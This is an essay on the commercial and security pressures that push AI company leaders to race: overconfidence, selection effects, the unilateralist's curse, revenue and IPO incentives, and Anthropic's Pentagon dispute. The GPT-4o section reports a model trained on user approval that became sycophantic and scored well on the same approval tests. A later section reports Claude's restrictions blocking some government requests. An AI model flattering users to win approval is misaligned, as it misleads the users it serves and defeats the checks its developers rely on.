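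A rival theory predicts that any organisation under serious threat will become cautious, or at least rigid. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed earlier research, without collecting new data, and argued that people and organisations narrow their attention when something threatens their vital interests. They take in less information, decisions move up to fewer people, and the organisation falls back on what it already does best. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) were still asking researchers to work out which threats produce rigidity and where the theory stops applying.

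The two theories may describe different companies. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies of how companies behave below their targets. Four showed more risk-taking as performance fell and two showed less. Drawing on later work by March and Shapira, Audia and Greve proposed that managers also watch a survival point, the level of performance at which the company fails, and respond to whichever point is closer. A large company can survive years of poor results, so its managers focus on the target and take risks to reach it, while managers of a small company focus on the survival point and become careful.

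They tested this on 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, using factory expansion as the risky decision. When performance fell further below target, small shipbuilders took less risk, while large ones took the same amount or more. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but the result fits the idea that a company's resources affect how it responds to missing its targets.

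On this account, Google should respond to falling behind more boldly than a start-up that depends on investors. But the prediction is about financial risk, such as a shipbuilder risking its own money to expand a factory. An AI company that spends less time testing a model may be making the financially safe choice, while most of the added danger falls on other people. A company worried about its survival could therefore cut back on testing while it is being cautious with money. Rigidity could have the same effect if the company is best at releasing products quickly.

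### Measuring overconfidence

Leaders may also take too much risk because they overestimate their own abilities. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) inferred such overconfidence from how long chief executives held their stock options. An option lets its holder buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. Because a chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on one company, a prudent chief executive should cash in options fairly soon after the rules allow it, provided the share price has risen enough. A chief executive who keeps them until the final year is betting that the shares will go on rising.

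Malmendier and Tate applied this test to 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Of 661 chief executives, 85 had held options into the final year before they expired. They were passing up large gains, since the typical share price was about three and a half times the price fixed in the option. Those who held on did not do better on average, which counts against inside knowledge as the explanation. On a related version of the measure, keeping the options beat cashing them in and buying the S&P 500 only 46 percent of the time.

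The overconfident executives' investment depended more on how much cash their companies had. Malmendier and Tate explain this with a model. An overconfident chief executive overrates his own projects, so he wants to invest too much. He also thinks the market undervalues his company, so he dislikes selling new shares to pay for them. He therefore overinvests when the company has plenty of cash and holds back when it would have to raise money from shareholders.

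Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, found the pattern again in data from 1996 to 2012, though it was modest in size. They also review evidence that overconfident chief executives make more acquisitions, which investors receive badly, and that their companies tend to be better at innovation. In one survey they cite, finance chiefs gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the stock market's return, but the actual return fell inside only 36 percent of the time.

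Researchers disagree about whether keeping options reveals a personal trait. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compared the measure with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities and found that those who kept their options had many of the characteristics associated with overconfidence, including lower general ability. Bayat, in *Does CEOs' Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, followed chief executives from one company to another and concluded that the decision depends considerably on the company and the market. Malmendier and Tate's data are also noisy. When they built the measure from two databases, the two versions had a correlation of only 0.56.

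Nobody can apply the test to Altman or Amodei, because it needs years of option records from a listed company. The executives in the model hold back from selling shares because they think outside investors undervalue them. If Altman or Amodei is overconfident, he might not hold back in the same way. AI companies have raised enormous sums from investors who seem to share their leaders' optimism, so he may not think he is selling shares for too little.

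Expecting high returns is also different from underestimating the chance of a catastrophe, but a sense of control could connect the two. Malmendier and Tate cite research suggesting that chief executives who pick a project are likely to believe they can control its outcome, and so underestimate the chance of failure. An AI leader who thinks this way could sincerely believe that AI has a 25 percent chance of going very badly for the world and still think his own next model is very unlikely to be the cause. That would reconcile some leaders' public warnings with their decisions, but nobody has measured whether they think this way.

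### Who founds the companies and who stays

Even if no leader's judgement were biased, the leaders as a group could still underestimate the risk. Suppose 100 people could found an AI company. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe are spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent, and the average, 20 percent, is correct. If only those who put the risk below 10 percent go ahead, the founders' average estimate will be 5 percent. Each founder reasoned as well as they could, but the people who overestimated the risk stayed out.

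The same selection can happen after a company is founded. Employees who come to think the risk is too high are more likely to leave, and those who remain will hear fewer objections. Promotion may add to the effect. Malmendier and Tate report a study finding that companies are more likely to choose overconfident senior executives as chief executive, especially when the company stands to benefit from heavy investment. Another study they describe found that boards force out chief executives with unusually low or high optimism more often than moderate optimists, which suggests that boards limit selection at both extremes. But the research covers ordinary listed companies, not ones like Meta and SpaceXAI that a single person controls.

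The leaders' stated estimates of the risk do not fit the simplest version of this argument. Amodei's estimate is slightly higher than the experts' figure in the MIT FutureTech survey, although the two estimates are for different events. If he is typical, the industry has not selected for people who think the danger is small.

Leading an AI company may select for people who think they can reduce catastrophic risk. That belief gives them an extra reason to race, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Amodei's career shows that a worried person may leave one AI company and start another. If two founders each believe they are the more careful one, at least one is wrong. That mistake would be unsurprising, because people tend to overrate their skill compared with the average, and Malmendier and Tate cite evidence that executives are particularly prone to this.

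### The unilateralist's curse

A further problem arises when several people can each decide alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They considered a group whose members all want the best outcome for everyone. Each member can take an action that affects them all, but must judge from imperfect evidence whether it would do more good than harm. If any one of them acts, the rest have to live with the result.

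Suppose that five AI developers are considering a dangerous step, and that each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67 percent. With ten developers, that chance rises to 89 percent. If selection has filled the industry with optimists who each make the mistake 40 percent of the time, it is 92 percent with only five developers.

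In this example, the developer who goes ahead is the one whose judgement erred furthest towards optimism. No developer is greedy or afraid of losing, so the curse would remain even without any commercial reward for being first.

The developers would make this mistake less often if they decided together. If the step needed the agreement of at least three of the five, they would wrongly approve it only about 6 percent of the time. Requiring all five to agree would cut that to 0.03 percent, but if each developer recognises a safe step only 80 percent of the time, it would also block about two safe steps in three.

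A developer can also correct for the curse on her own by treating the others' restraint as evidence. Suppose she first thought the step as likely to be safe as dangerous, and her own tests then justified 80 percent confidence that it was safe. If she learns that four equally capable developers examined the same step and judged it dangerous, her confidence should fall to about 1.5 percent.

In practice, she would rarely learn that much. A rival that has not taken the step may have judged it dangerous, or may not yet know how to take it. Real developers will also often be wrong together, because they hire from the same universities and use many of the same safety tests. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance that at least one of five developers would go ahead would be 20 percent, the same as for a single developer. The real figure probably lies between 20 and 67 percent. Competition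 could push it up again, because a developer who doubts that the step is safe may follow once the first one has gone ahead.

### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a "code red", after Google's Gemini 3, released in November, beat OpenAI's model on several benchmark tests. He told employees that ChatGPT had to improve so that it did not fall behind Google and Anthropic, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025), which relays reporting by The Information. He wanted it to be faster, more reliable, better at generating images and better tailored to each user. To free people for this work, he postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI delays advertising to combat Google's AI competition*.

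*Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI planned for the code red to last eight weeks and end in late January with a major product release. In the meantime, the company released a new model, GPT-5.2, in mid-December. Fidji Simo, the head of its applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, although the extra resources had helped.

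OpenAI was still far ahead in users, with more than 800 million a week for ChatGPT against 650 million a month for Gemini. But it was also used to having the best model, and if that was its aspiration level, the company was now below it. A person briefed on the company's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman treats new competitors like a pandemic, to be fought before they gain traction. "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," he has said.

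A company that falls below its aspiration level is expected to take more risk, and in one respect OpenAI did. To defend its position, it delayed several sources of revenue that it was counting on to break even by 2030. In other respects the memo looks more like threat rigidity, because the chief executive moved people from newer ventures to the product the company knew best. However, an employee who works on ChatGPT described the mood as focused rather than panicked, and welcomed the change because the company had been getting distracted. Sensible managers might have written the same memo. Each theory explains part of what happened, so the episode is poor evidence for choosing between them.

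OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3 better fits the pattern of following a rival's last move. Google had declared a code red after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI had called earlier ones in response to DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. But players in the experiment were responding to a rival's Unsafe choice, whereas OpenAI was responding to a strong product, and making a chatbot answer faster need not make it more dangerous.

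The effect on safety is the least clear part of the episode. Altman did not say exactly which fixes should come first, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Postponing work on autonomous agents might have reduced some risks. Kahn and colleagues describe no change to safety testing or to the staff who do it, but they were writing on 17 December, with most of the eight weeks still to run. To tell whether the fear of falling behind made OpenAI less careful, an outsider would need to know how much testing it had planned for GPT-5.2 before the memo and how much it did afterwards.

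## Revenue, investors and user numbers as signals

Chief executives hear within hours about sales, user numbers and lost benchmark tests, like the one that led to OpenAI's code red. Evidence about catastrophic risk reaches them slowly, if at all, and the clearest evidence, a catastrophe, would come too late to help.

### Fast and slow feedback

Suppose a company spends a day asking users to compare a new version of its chatbot with the old one, and 52 percent of 10,000 answers favour the new version. If users liked the two equally, a result this good would turn up only about once in 30,000 such tests.

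The company's leader is also unsure whether each release carries a 0.1 percent or a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and thinks the two equally likely. After ten releases without a catastrophe, he should be only 55 percent confident in the lower figure. To reach 95 percent, he would need about 150 safe releases in a row. If the higher figure is correct, he has less than a 5 percent chance of getting that many.

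Companies can learn about risks before a disaster happens by testing models for dangerous abilities and studying near misses. But experts disagree about what those results mean, and revenue figures are easier to understand. In October 2026, news came out that Anthropic's revenue had grown 45 percent in three months, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called this "not good growth" and reported that prediction markets implied a fall of about 4 percent in the company's value. Leaders have no comparable figure for the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to collect a winning bet on it.

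### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between good user numbers and a vague warning from its own testers when it was updating GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

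The fault began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the clicks and several other changes together weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch, said it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly call it sycophantic, and no launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

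OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well to it, and said a week later that this was "the wrong call". Its account does not name who made the decision, so it isn't evidence of what Altman knew or wanted. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, and that the team in charge of the chatbot's tone had found it too eager to validate users. If that report is right, the team's warning was less vague than OpenAI's account suggests.

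OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over it, even when A/B tests look good.

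The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between versions and how much they used each one. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then judged it partly by the same standard, so a model that flattered people would do well at both stages.

### When a measure replaces the goal

Accounting researchers call a manager's tendency to treat a measure as the goal it stands for "surrogation". For instance, a company that wants satisfied customers might measure satisfaction with a survey, and its managers might come to care about the survey score instead. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler had volunteers act as managers of a company with a stated strategy, and paid some of them according to a single measure of the strategy's success and others according to several. Those paid on a single measure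 were more likely to treat it as the strategy itself. This is probably because people replace a hard question (are customers satisfied?) with an easier one (is the score up?), and people with several measures can more easily remember that none of them is the real goal.

OpenAI had several measures, but the ones from users all reflected how much people liked the model. This may have made it easier to forget that users can like answers that are bad for them. The research fits this case imperfectly, because the experiment was about pay, which OpenAI's account does not mention. OpenAI's staff also discussed whether to hold the model back, so they had not simply forgotten the difference between approval and quality. They may have had a sensible reason to trust the numbers, too. If testers find something slightly off in most new models and it rarely matters, a company that always waited would release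 almost nothing. OpenAI has not said how often such warnings are right.

The sycophancy episode also doesn't show that OpenAI would ignore a failed test for, say, help with biological weapons. The company says its safety tests can block a launch, and the expert testers' impressions did not have that status. But a new kind of catastrophic risk might first show up as such an impression, before anyone has built a test for it. Sycophancy was visible to millions of users within two days, and OpenAI could undo the update, but a more dangerous fault might not be noticed so quickly or be reversible.

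### Money already committed

Contracts for computing power make it more expensive to pause in response to a warning. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a company $5 billion in revenue. If the company can stop paying for $3 billion of computing power during the pause, its net loss is $2 billion, but if a contract commits it to paying anyway, it loses the full $5 billion. A leader who has signed such a contract therefore needs a stronger reason to pause, even though the danger is the same.

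Anthropic's commitments came to roughly $800 billion in its filing of 26 October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, and to $895.4 billion in the amended version a week later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, so the amended total equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The commitments fall due over many years, but Anthropic can comfortably pay for them only if its sales keep growing fast, and for that it needs models that customers prefer to its rivals'.

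Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that growth already mattered more to the company than short-term profit. After an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power and reported a loss of $567 million, just before it was due to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) still led with the slowdown as well as the loss.

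Stock-market investors have since added their expectations. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to a CNBC figure cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, the first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97. At the offer price, a 1 percent fall erases about $15 billion in market value, a loss visible to Amodei and every employee who owns shares.

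However, raising money also gives a company more freedom to pause. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the flotation. Together with the $81.3 billion, that would cover about three years of operating costs at the third-quarter level, even if the company sold nothing. Anthropic could therefore survive a long pause, at least until the larger computing bills came due, but it would lose its position and the growth that its investors have paid for. Audia and Greve found that companies take more risk in this situation, because failure is far away and managers are focused on the target.

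OpenAI publishes less about its finances. In November 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year, and that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Those commitments were about 70 times its annual revenue, although the figure is a year old and the two companies may not count commitments in the same way. In September 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions and under pressure to justify them with ever better models. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, but its private investors still want a return.

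The whole industry faces this pressure. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years. A 10 percent annual return on that spending would require $700 billion in annual profit, about five times what Alphabet earned in 2025. Mills concludes that each company must outpace its competitors to earn its share, which they can't all do.

Google and Meta, by contrast, can pay for AI out of other businesses. Alphabet made a profit of more than $130 billion in 2025 and Meta made about $60 billion, mostly from advertising. If Google DeepMind held back a model for six months, Alphabet would still have its advertising income, whereas Anthropic sells little except access to its models. Income from other businesses weakens one pressure to race, but it also lets a company race for longer. Alphabet also has existing revenue to protect, because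 a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens Google's search business. Meta's income allows Zuckerberg either to wait or to spend heavily on catching up, and nobody can force him to wait.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

American companies must file a document called an S-1 before they first sell shares to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company has to balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This is weaker than a promise to put the mission first, because the directors may give up profit for safety but may also decide that more revenue serves humanity.

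Delaware law, which governs the company, does not specify how much weight directors must give to profit and public benefit either. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and courts will generally uphold a decision that informed directors made without a conflict of interest. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors could not easily have refused Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner, but directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken such doubts into account. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in the same article that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

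A company that Anthropic's founders control holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so investors can't simply vote for a leader who would release models faster. Their influence comes indirectly, through the share price. If it falls, Anthropic has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount of money, and its employees' shares are worth less, which makes it easier for a rival to hire them.

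Anthropic's filing warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and that the company may become less able to measure whether its models are behaving as intended. According to a chart in Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), the risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the section contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

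These warnings are poor evidence of how much Anthropic's leaders care about safety. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so a leader who cared only about money would have included them too. The business plan is more informative. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to have AI increasingly improve AI, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also finds that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

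In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the following month, Amodei (2026) called for legislation with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This is compatible with what he told investors in the filing, despite the apparent conflict, if he is in something like a stag hunt, where a leader who won't slow down alone can sincerely want a law that slows everybody. But one would expect the same essay and filing from a leader who wanted to look responsible without giving anything up, so they don't show whether he is sincere.

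### Revenue given up

In the same essay, Amodei makes the stronger claim that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Such sacrifices, if real and large, would be better evidence than any statement. He gives no sums in that sentence, but some cases are public.

Anthropic's earliest commercial sacrifice may have been its most expensive. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a lead among consumers that Anthropic has never closed. If Claude had come out first, some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users might be Anthropic's, though no one can say how many. Anthropic was a small company that might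 have struggled to serve them, and few people in the industry expected a chatbot to become so popular. The chance to release first later proved very valuable, but Anthropic's leaders probably didn't know how valuable it would be when they gave it up.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese ownership, which Amodei later said cost several hundred million dollars. If the cost was $300 million, that is less than two days' revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, but it was more than 5 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time of the decision. Anthropic says that its third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier, so it must have been earning less than $5.7 billion a year then. The motive is less clear, because cutting off Chinese companies also made it harder for potential rivals to learn from Claude and pleased American officials.

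Anthropic has also lost government business by refusing to drop its limits on military use, and it warns investors that the dispute could drive away other customers. These cases make it hard to argue that its leaders always choose the most profitable course, but they don't show how much the leaders would give up now. A company with little revenue loses little by waiting, and a similar delay would cost Anthropic more now that its revenue has grown.

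In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Willingness to delay going public is a fair test but not a decisive one, since a leader who thinks the safest company needs to stay at the frontier would want the $81.3 billion as much as one who simply wants to win. Telling these motives apart would require seeing what Anthropic does when safety conflicts with staying at the frontier.

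### Whether safety sells

If customers, employees and investors reward caution, leaders may not often have to choose between safety and revenue. The case that caution is rewarded is strongest for employees. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but AI companies do compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about the technology.

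Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. Large businesses have good reason to want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, but they may have chosen Claude mainly because it is good at writing software, and sales figures can't show how much each reason mattered.

Consumers have sometimes preferred less cautious models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had warned staff in an October message that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. The goals accompanying the message included increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

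Investors don't seem to demand much caution either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Yet Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). One day's trading reflects many things, and some buyers may value the company's reputation for safety among businesses. But the rise suggests that investors did not see the loss of these allies as a serious threat to profits.

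Much of this disagreement arises because people use "safety" to mean different things. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's own customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers who notice accidents that hurt customers can punish the company by leaving. They have much less reason to leave over a small risk that the model helps someone start a pandemic, since switching to a rival would not protect them.

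Legal liability can't make a company bear the full harm of a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. If an accident killed a million people, the harm would come to $10 trillion at the $10 million per life that American agencies use. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public. Removing a 1 percent chance of such an accident would be worth $100 billion to the public but at most $15 billion to Anthropic's shareholders. A leader who spent $50 billion to remove that risk would be doing the right thing for the world, but his investors would lose at least $35 billion.

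Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that covers only a few developers. The insurer would have its own money at stake and could charge careless companies more. The premiums would give leaders a regular dollar figure for catastrophic risk alongside their revenue. Premiums would be hard to set, however, because insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes. Anthropic also warns in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the losses from one.

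## National security as a demand and as a reason

A government can buy from an AI company like any other customer, but it can also punish the company for refusing, as the US government did to Anthropic in 2026. National security also affects leaders' decisions when no official has asked them for anything, because several argue that they can't slow down while China is trying to catch up.

### The contract and the two refusals

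American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

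That autumn, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

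Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence requires.

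Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws.

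OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. Altman said that it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful" wording and tied its limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Government lawyers would decide what the law allowed in doubtful cases, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that held even where no law applied. Amodei told his staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". On 2 March, after public criticism, Altman admitted that he had rushed the deal and announced an amendment, which covered surveillance but not weapons. Under the amendment, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further agreement.

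### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth objected mainly that a company wanted a veto over military decisions. A serious democratic argument supports this objection. Americans can vote out a president who abuses surveillance, and Congress can forbid the abuse, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier added its own limits, the military's options would depend on which company had won the contract. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not supply a system that missions depend on while reserving control over lawful uses of it.

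The department also had practical worries. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and he complained that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer during an attack.

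Michael's other example was a question an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports that Anthropic gave the court linked the question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to that use.

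Anthropic answered the fear of sabotage with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the military tests each new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence, but the military will want new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, which also supports the Pentagon's position. One known case arose at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

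These arguments justify changing supplier more clearly than they justify a blacklist. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the judges the government could simply not buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs. The Pentagon could reply that contractors had built Claude into their own products, so cancelling one contract would not have removed it. That supports keeping Claude out of military systems, but not Hegseth's original announcement, which barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to defence.

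### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress let only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of the two laws. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under the older law and the Constitution. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its own model. She relied partly on the officials' actions, which would have been unlikely if they had really feared sabotage. On 4 March,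 the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed with Amodei how the government might work with Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

The ruling left the designation under the 2018 law in place. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having a court manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

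On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, so it did not matter that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

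The definitions explain most of the difference between the rulings, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The judges do disagree about motive, since Lin found retaliation and the majority in Washington did not. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of former officials backed the request, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed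 three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

### What refusing cost

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million, Anthropic would have received about $100 million a year, or roughly 2 percent of its revenue when it signed. The full $200 million is little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

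Suppose, with invented figures, that an executive expects a refusal to lose the company a $100 million contract and to carry a 20 percent chance of a $2 billion penalty. The expected cost is $500 million, of which $400 million comes from the penalty. Before February 2026, an executive might reasonably have put the chance of such a penalty near zero, since Hegseth's department had never treated an American AI company this way. Even if Anthropic wins in court, other executives now know that a penalty can last for most of a year while judges consider it.

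Competitors quickly took over Anthropic's classified military work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved away from Claude by 10 September. He also told reporters that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, SpaceXAI's model, faster than either. Michael was not a neutral judge, but the military did find substitutes. This gives some support to the replacement argument, which holds that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work. However, the public dispute also put pressure on OpenAI to tighten its surveillance terms, so Anthropic's refusal may have changed the terms OpenAI agreed to.

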